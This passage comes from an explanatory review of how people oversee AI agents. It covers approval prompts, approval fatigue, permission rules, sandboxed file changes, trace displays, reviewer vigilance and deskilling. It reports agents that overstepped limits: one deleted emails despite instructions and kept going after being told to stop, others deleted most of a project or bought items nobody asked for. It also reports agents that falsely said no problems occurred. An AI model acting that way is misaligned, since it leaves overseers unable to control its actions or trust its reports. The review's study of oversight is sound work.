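| Plan approval | Read the planned steps and replace a reseller with the museum's own site | The museum turns out to be closed on Saturday |
| Standing permission | Let the agent browse freely but never read her email | The rule doesn't fit a case she didn't foresee |
| Live monitoring | Watch the browser and take over | She looks away when the agent picks the wrong date |
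| Approval of an action | Confirm or refuse the payment | The prompt shows the price but not the date |
| Review afterwards | Read the agent's summary and its *trace*, the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning | The tickets are non-refundable |

Mistakes are easiest to fix in the plan, but many are made only later. By the final review, all of them have been made and some can't be undone.

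Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they oversee agents and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end, and 51% set limits in advance. Some 40% let the agent run with little monitoring. (They could choose more than one answer.)

A checkpoint works only if the agent can't skip it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only more text for the model to take into account. A reliable checkpoint has to be part of the software that carries out the agent's actions.

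*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a principle of interruptibility, under which people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers of the document, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

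### What a prompt has to convey

Many coding agents show the user a command before running it. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands to check whether the file existed, print an error if it didn't, make the replacement and search for the result. The user had to decipher the whole chain to learn that it would change one word.

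Short commands can be harder to judge than long ones. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command executes whatever code is in that file. It can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, so even an expert can't judge it from the text alone.

A useful prompt would instead show what the action will do, how far it reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and how it relates to the task. Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up script (an invented example):

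| | What the prompt should show |
|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes 214 files |
| Scope | All of them are in your Photos folder, outside the project |
| Reversibility | No backup exists |
| Link to the task | You asked for the removal of old log files |

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Clear limits on access made 81% of them more willing to agree to a request, and 67% were less willing when it didn't fit the task. Several interviewees also considered whether they could recover from a mistake.

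A refusal also needs a clear meaning. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued in another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean that it should leave that file alone, or that it should give up on anything requiring her password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

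### Reports of damaged files

To find out how agents damage files, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that overwrote, deleted or leaked files, or could have. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses.

Failures of user review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do (some involved both). Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs its commands to 218, so user review was often one of several safeguards that failed.

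Turning prompts off was thus a more common factor than approving an unclear prompt. But we can't tell from the reports how dangerous this is, because nobody knows how many people turn prompts off without trouble. If half of all sessions ran without prompts, we might expect more than 80 such cases among 290 reports. The reports also leave out cases where a prompt prevented damage. The labels are also uncertain, because an AI agent assigned most of them and the researchers then reviewed its work.

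Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the affected data, or other irreversible harm, such as a leaked password.

### An experiment with clearer prompts

Sometimes a reviewer needs more than a precise description of the agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note among the invoices leads the agent to copy the raw data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks innocent, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

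The proposed prompt quotes the user's original restriction and uses the system's records, not the agent's description, to show the exact action. It then states the combined effect: the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and sending it would give them to the auditor. Each part of that statement links to the recorded events behind it, so the reviewer can check it.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions with 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe:

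| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further. The last version had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it after adjustment, but the interval ranged from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version.

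The benefit would be smaller if unsafe requests were rare. If ten out of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people responded at the same rates as in the experiment, replacing the short description with the last version would prevent about three unsafe approvals. But people would also wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 4.7 more hours reviewing. That is worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft. People who rarely see an unsafe request would probably also read less carefully than these volunteers.

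Hossain and colleagues also assumed in the experiment that the statement of the consequence was correct, and they haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong or incomplete one. In separate tests, the software that would produce these statements detected 89% of 120 violations. For the violations it missed, a reviewer could see a clear, well-organised prompt that didn't mention the problem.

The same software helped more when it blocked actions by itself. For one agent, it cut the number of malicious test runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. This supports blocking clear violations automatically and asking people only about uncertain cases. But automatic blocking requires complete records of what the agent did. When records were incomplete and the software blocked everything it couldn't verify,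 the agent completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts may start approving them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. They report that Anthropic introduced Auto Mode, in which a model reviews actions on the user's behalf, partly to reduce this fatigue.

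A high approval rate can mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that most requests are fine. Suppose two out of every 100 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses both, along with five others that she finds unclear, approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses seven at random has the same approval rate, but he will usually have approved both harmful requests. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company would have to know which requests were harmful, for example by planting some in a test environment.

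Self-reports are better evidence of fatigue. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend not to notice or admit this. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

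Approval fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. Software that learns from them might wrongly treat 40 hurried clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user is happy for an agent to install packages. Attackers can also exploit approval fatigue.

However, people who approve everything in advance may still be supervising the agent. Casper and Mindermann cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped judging each step so that they could watch the work as a whole. Whether that is safer depends on whether they notice a harmful action before it takes effect.

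### When more prompts make oversight worse

If each prompt makes a reviewer less attentive to the next, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation, not a study of people. A guard (software that scores how risky each action is) either allows an action or passes it to a reviewer. She catches every dangerous action until she has reviewed $C$ requests, and then becomes less reliable:

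$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is her chance of catching a dangerous action and $\ell$ is the number of requests she has reviewed. If $C$ is 25, her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking:

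| Capacity $C$ | Best share to pass on | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too few actions leaves dangerous ones to the guard, but sending too many tires her before she reaches the dangerous ones. This is like choosing an alert threshold, except that the number of alerts also affects how well she reviews them.

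However, reducing the number of prompts helps only if the guard is good at choosing which ones to drop. Suppose an agent makes 125 requests in a day, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and $C$ is 25:

| What the guard passes on | Dangerous requests she sees | Dangerous requests she catches |
|---|---|---|
| All 125 requests | 10 | 4.8 |
| 40 requests, including all the dangerous ones | 10 | 9.4 |
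| 40 requests chosen at random | 3.2 | 3.0 |

If the guard is no better than chance, a reviewer does best by reviewing every request, because even when exhausted she catches one dangerous request in five. Before cutting prompts because its reviewers are tired, a company should check which actions the guard would then allow.

The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to data from real reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break. It also isn't always clear which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model judge the actions in the roles of three reviewers, it rated 87 of the 125 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. The simulation is a good reason to measure how many requests people can review well, but it can't be used to determine that number.

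### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide once for a whole type of action. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, it tried to read private messages and buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

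One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote rules |
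|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

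The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". This postponed most decisions until the agent made a request, which participants usually approved. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

It is less clear why they approved so much. People who disliked an action may have set it to "never" and so seen no prompts for it, leaving more permissive people to answer them. This can explain only part of the result at most, because even if participants would have refused every case that their rules settled without a prompt, they would still have approved 54% of all overreach, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Their rules may also have made them feel protected, so that they judged each request less strictly. Participants in all three groups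 reported a high level of control, although one group blocked far less than the others.

"Ask" is a reasonable choice for someone who can't foresee what the agent will want to do. Three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so a rule of "never spend money" would also have stopped the agent from booking a ride to the airport. Yan suggests narrower rules, which might depend on the recipient or the amount. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for access to private information, where every attempt was overreach and "never" would have prevented it without blocking any necessary action. When the agent then asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed.

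The study has important limits. Nobody lost real money or privacy, and some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause approval fatigue, so the experiment may make approving each action look better than it would over a month of use.

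Standing permissions can also outlast the task that justified them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A permission that expired when the first task ended might have prevented this.

### Reviewing changes before they take effect

Software can avoid much of this trade-off for file changes by letting the agent work on a provisional version. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and then accepts or discards the changes. She can review the effects of the agent's commands while she can still undo them, rather than having to predict them beforehand.

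The system also shows the agent the effects of each command. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and they needed less input from users.

This doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or revealing a password to an attacker. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. The user can also miss a harmful change in the final review if it is one of 300.

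### Displays of the agent's work

Reviewers often have to look beyond changed files to how the agent reached its result. Designers can present its trace in several ways:

| Display | What it shows | What a reviewer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Every action in order, often with screenshots | The one important step among hundreds |
| Summary | A short account of the work | An error within a step, or a false account |
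| Difference view | What the agent added, changed or removed | What it read, sent or failed to do |
| Links from claims to steps | The action or source behind each claim | Places where the agent should have looked but didn't |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of displays for overseeing AI agents, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI, which shows a timeline with summaries, screenshots and a final answer. All 12 worked at a large technology company and were familiar with agents, but working with the agent, they still got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

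In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled through the relevant section of the website. This omission is hard to spot in a timeline that lists only the actions the agent took.

The second study compared a flowchart of the agent's process, a summary with citations, and a "specification" summary. People found the fewest errors with the flowchart and the most with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. People can miss a mistake in how a plan was carried out because the plan itself is sensible, much as they can find a wrong answer more convincing when it comes with a fluent explanation. But participants also felt lost when a display showed too little of the process.

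The researchers then built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium question, one requirement would be four visits in a year, and an assumption might be that a two-year-old needs no ticket. A reader can check each one without following every click the agent makes.

People found errors faster with this display ($g$ = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed ($g$ = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right ($g$ = 0.85). All three estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants. Still, a company that measured only speed and confidence would conclude that the display was a clear success, so it would also need to check how many errors people found.

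Outside the laboratory, people seldom read an agent's whole activity record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes a study of four software engineers, who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning or logs, but 42% sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey also found that 58% wanted permanent activity records, which can be useful after an incident even if nobody reads them on an ordinary day.

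The activity record should come from the software that carries out the actions, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In the reports of damaged files where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. In one case, an agent erased a file and just afterwards reported that no problems had occurred.

### Deciding how much freedom to give an agent

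The companion report to the Singapore Consensus distinguishes auditability, the ability to reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, the ability to understand what it did. A complete log of 5,000 tool calls could make an agent auditable without making it legible. To make an agent legible, developers should combine its plan, its tool calls and signs of whether it followed the rules into one coherent account. The organisation that uses the agent should decide which consequential actions the software flags to users as they happen.

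Under the principle of *human oversight*, people make decisions at defined points based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Casper and Mindermann point to Singapore's framework for agents, which lists four occasions for asking a person: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. For other actions, an organisation can use live monitoring, batch review or help from another AI.

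These principles fit the evidence on prompts fairly well, but they summarise emerging practice and nobody has tested them together. The organisation still has to make the hardest judgement, which is what counts as high-stakes or unusual. The companion report covers agents that malfunction, are misused or are compromised, but not agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goals.

The companion report also recommends *graduated autonomy*, which means relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A long history of approvals is weak evidence of reliability, because tired reviewers may approve actions without checking them properly. The organisation needs someone with enough time to check a random sample of actions carefully. If none of 300 checked actions is harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions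 a day would take about five harmful ones. A clean sample of that size might therefore justify letting the agent edit drafts unsupervised, but not make payments.

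## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

As an AI system becomes more reliable, the people who oversee it have less to do, and what remains is harder. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in chemical plants and similar systems in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Engineers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the rest to operators, who had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the plant is behaving unusually, but operators no longer had the routine work that kept them in practice.

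Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before. She also pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. The same could happen in radiology once every new doctor has trained with AI.

### What happens to people who only watch

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people look at a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. After half an hour, they were missing more of the double steps. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

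People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of an AI's errors as the AI improves, although the number she misses can still fall.

Watching also gives people a weaker grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, defined *situation awareness* as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A programmer who writes her own code knows what she changed an hour ago and why, but if she has approved 40 of an agent's changes, she may have seen each one and still not know what the next will break. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with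 an automated adviser. When it failed, those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide.

The consequences can be fatal. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control, and all 228 people on board died.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three *cognitive forcing* methods, which are meant to make people think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

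Without forcing, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. With forcing, they either decided first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The three methods worked about equally well, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | AI without forcing | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
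| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI.

Forcing also barely changed accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. These are rough estimates, but they fit the clinical studies of Campagner and colleagues, in which clinicians also answered first and often kept wrong answers when the AI was right. A hospital with a more accurate AI might still want forcing if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

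Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide here, as they were with hedged answers.

Buçinca and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that forcing mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers that named the right ingredient to replace from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the others. A gap appears only when the replacement also had to be right. Fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second,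 and this difference in gains could be due to chance. The people who enjoy effortful thinking were also the ones who trusted and liked the system less with forcing.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example of such a question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

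Participants with AI could consult ChatGPT next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The table shows how often participants answered correctly in the first and third experiments:

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
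| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they opened it and the AI was wrong, they followed the AI 80% of the time. Having the AI also made participants more confident in their answers (77%, against 65% without it), although the AI was wrong about half the time.

The 80% figure overstates the problem. Participants followed the AI on about 42% of the questions it got wrong, counting those on which they never opened the chat. Many would have given the same tempting answer without it. Accuracy was only 14 points lower than without AI, which suggests that the AI replaced a right answer in about a third of the cases where participants followed its wrong one. The experiment also can't distinguish people who accepted an answer without thinking from those who read the explanation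 and found it convincing.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. Under the time limit, participants who used the chat at least twice answered 71% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and were slightly more likely to accept its right ones. So they became better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, instead of just more suspicious. But bonuses and feedback helped people without AI even more. As a result, a wrong AI answer lowered accuracy by 19 points with bonuses and feedback and by 12 points without them. (In this experiment, each participant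 answered only one question without AI, so these differences are imprecise.)

Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. The experiments show that people often accept wrong answers to short puzzles from an unfamiliar AI, but the results don't show how experienced staff treat an AI whose mistakes they know, or whether using AI weakens anyone's ability to think.

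### Planted errors and training

Reviewers seldom get immediate feedback outside the laboratory, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong. An organisation can plant errors to create some cases with known answers. Airports do this with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it. The airport can use the results to measure her attention, and seeing threats more often should help her find real ones.

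Planted errors can also show how many real ones a reviewer misses. Suppose a company plants 100 errors in an AI's output over a month, and its reviewer catches 70 of them (all numbers invented). She also finds 35 real errors. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, she has caught about 70% of the real ones too. There were then about 50, and she missed 15. In general,

$$\text{real errors missed} \approx \text{real errors found} \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

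where $d$ is the share of planted errors that she catches. The estimate is rough, because with 100 planted errors the true value of $d$ could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%.

Planting errors in the AI's output fails if they are easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer who learns that every planted error is a misspelt name may score 95% while missing wrong doses. The company should therefore copy errors that the AI has actually made, and update them when the AI changes. It should also count how many correct outputs each reviewer rejects, since a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. If the AI is an agent, the software must block a planted action, such as deleting a database, even if the reviewer approves it.

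Past errors are also useful for training. The AI search tool in the experiment on cars tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. Knowing this helps a user more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because she can check that figure first. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which intervening at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about errors in advance. Reviewers may therefore need a reminder of a known error when they reach a case where it could occur. However, people trained on known errors may look only for those.

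### Whether doctors lose skills after using AI

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

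The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, so that doctors had time to get used to the AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

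This is a large fall for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience, but other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. However, the reason for the examination was not recorded in more than a third of cases, so other differences between the patients may have gone unnoticed. Sánchez also lists the season and changes over time as possible explanations.

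The workload may have increased too. The study recorded 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 afterwards, 734 of them with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes from the effect of AI. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare the two groups when neither uses AI.

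If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may have paid less attention on days when no system was marking growths for them. The remedy depends on the cause. Practice without AI should restore a lost skill, but these doctors already did almost half of their examinations without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm:

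| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no significant difference between results before and after AI in either group. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

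The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less serious ones. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in how many of those doctors found.

### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

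In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, tool calls and text than its user can follow, so she starts to judge it by shortcuts, such as whether its plan sounds reasonable. As she does less of the work herself, she loses practice and knows less about the task, which makes her less able to notice the agent's mistakes.

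Mitchell and colleagues add that user fatigue could also affect the agent. If a company trains its agent on which actions users approve, and tired users approve anything with a confident, easy-to-read summary, the agent may learn to write such summaries whether or not the work is good. They present this as a potential feedback loop and haven't shown that it occurs. A company can guard against it by independently checking a sample of approved work before using approvals for training.

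They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. The tools do differ in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee agents. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many errors they catch. The evidence so far comes mostly from other kinds of work. It is much stronger for the claim that people follow an AI when it is wrong than for the claim that using one leaves them less capable afterwards.

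Their proposals include the following:

| Proposal | What the reviewer or organisation does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | She records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Less over-reliance in the experiment with meals |
| Stating reasons | She answers a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" | Research on critical thinking |
| Planted errors | The organisation checks whether she catches known faults, and arranges a break or retraining if she doesn't | Use in airport screening |
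| Rotation | She moves between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Research on fatigue |
| Unaided practice | She regularly does the task without AI | The general argument about lost practice |
| Separated roles | Someone who doesn't benefit from approval does the review | The general argument about incentives |

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments. Deciding first has the most direct support, though the evidence comes from people choosing ingredients, not overseeing agents. Stating reasons is a similar idea, but its effect could fade with repetition. A reviewer who answers 100 prompts a day at 30 seconds each spends 50 minutes writing reasons, and she may soon paste in the same sentence every time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using such prompts only at high-stakes moments.

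Separating roles is practical in a bank, where one employee can prepare a payment with an agent and another can approve it. It is harder for someone using an agent at home, who wants the task finished and is also the only one checking it.

They also suggest watching for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This pattern is easy to measure but ambiguous, because reviewers also get faster with experience. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know that their employer times them can also leave each request open longer without reading it.

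### Time, authority and blame

Even attentive, skilled reviewers need enough time to check properly. If a proper check takes two minutes, a reviewer can do 240 in an eight-hour day without a break. A target of 400 leaves her 72 seconds for each, so she must skip part of the check. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight.

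A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse an agent's action, and must not be penalised for using it. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing €50,000 of damage, and stopping it to investigate costs €500. Stopping it prevents €5,000 of damage on average, so the company should want her to do it. But nine out of ten such stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If her manager asks her to justify each of those, while nobody traces harmful approvals back to her, she will learn to approve. The company should judge a stop by what she knew at the time, instead of by whether the action turned out to be harmful.

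The opposite arrangement, blaming the reviewer for everything that goes wrong, is also unfair and can make systems less safe. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure despite having little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France 447, where much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had also left them with little practice for such an emergency.

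A company that makes a person responsible for approving an agent's actions can create the same situation. If the agent sends her 300 requests a day and one of the actions leaks customer data, the records will show that she approved it. Dismissing her would not reduce the number of requests or make the prompts clearer, so her replacement would probably make the same mistake. An investigation should also establish what the prompt showed her, how long she had to read it, and what happened to colleagues who had refused such requests before.

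## Using AI to help people check AI output

Developers of language models depend on human raters to judge a model's answers for training and testing. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones they preferred. Unlike a hospital reviewer, whose mistake affects one case, raters who keep accepting the same kind of false statement teach the model to produce more of them.

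Rating also gets harder as models improve. Most people can tell which of two short emails is more polite, but few can tell which of two 2,000-line programs has the more serious security flaw. If raters can't judge quality, they reward answers that only look good. Researchers use the term *amplified oversight* for attempts to keep human judgement useful by giving people help from AI.

AI can help people check AI output in two main ways. With *assistance*, the AI gives the rater material such as a critique or a set of quotations, and the rater decides. With *routing*, the AI and the person rate separately, and a rule chooses whose rating to use for each item, as in systems that learn to defer. A developer can combine the two by sending people only the items that are hard for the AI and giving them AI assistance on those.

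CriticGPT, an early example of assistance from OpenAI (2024), writes critiques of code to help raters find bugs. According to Shi and colleagues, it improved individual raters' performance (augmentation), but raters with its help did no better than the model alone (no complementarity).

### Routing doubtful sentences to people

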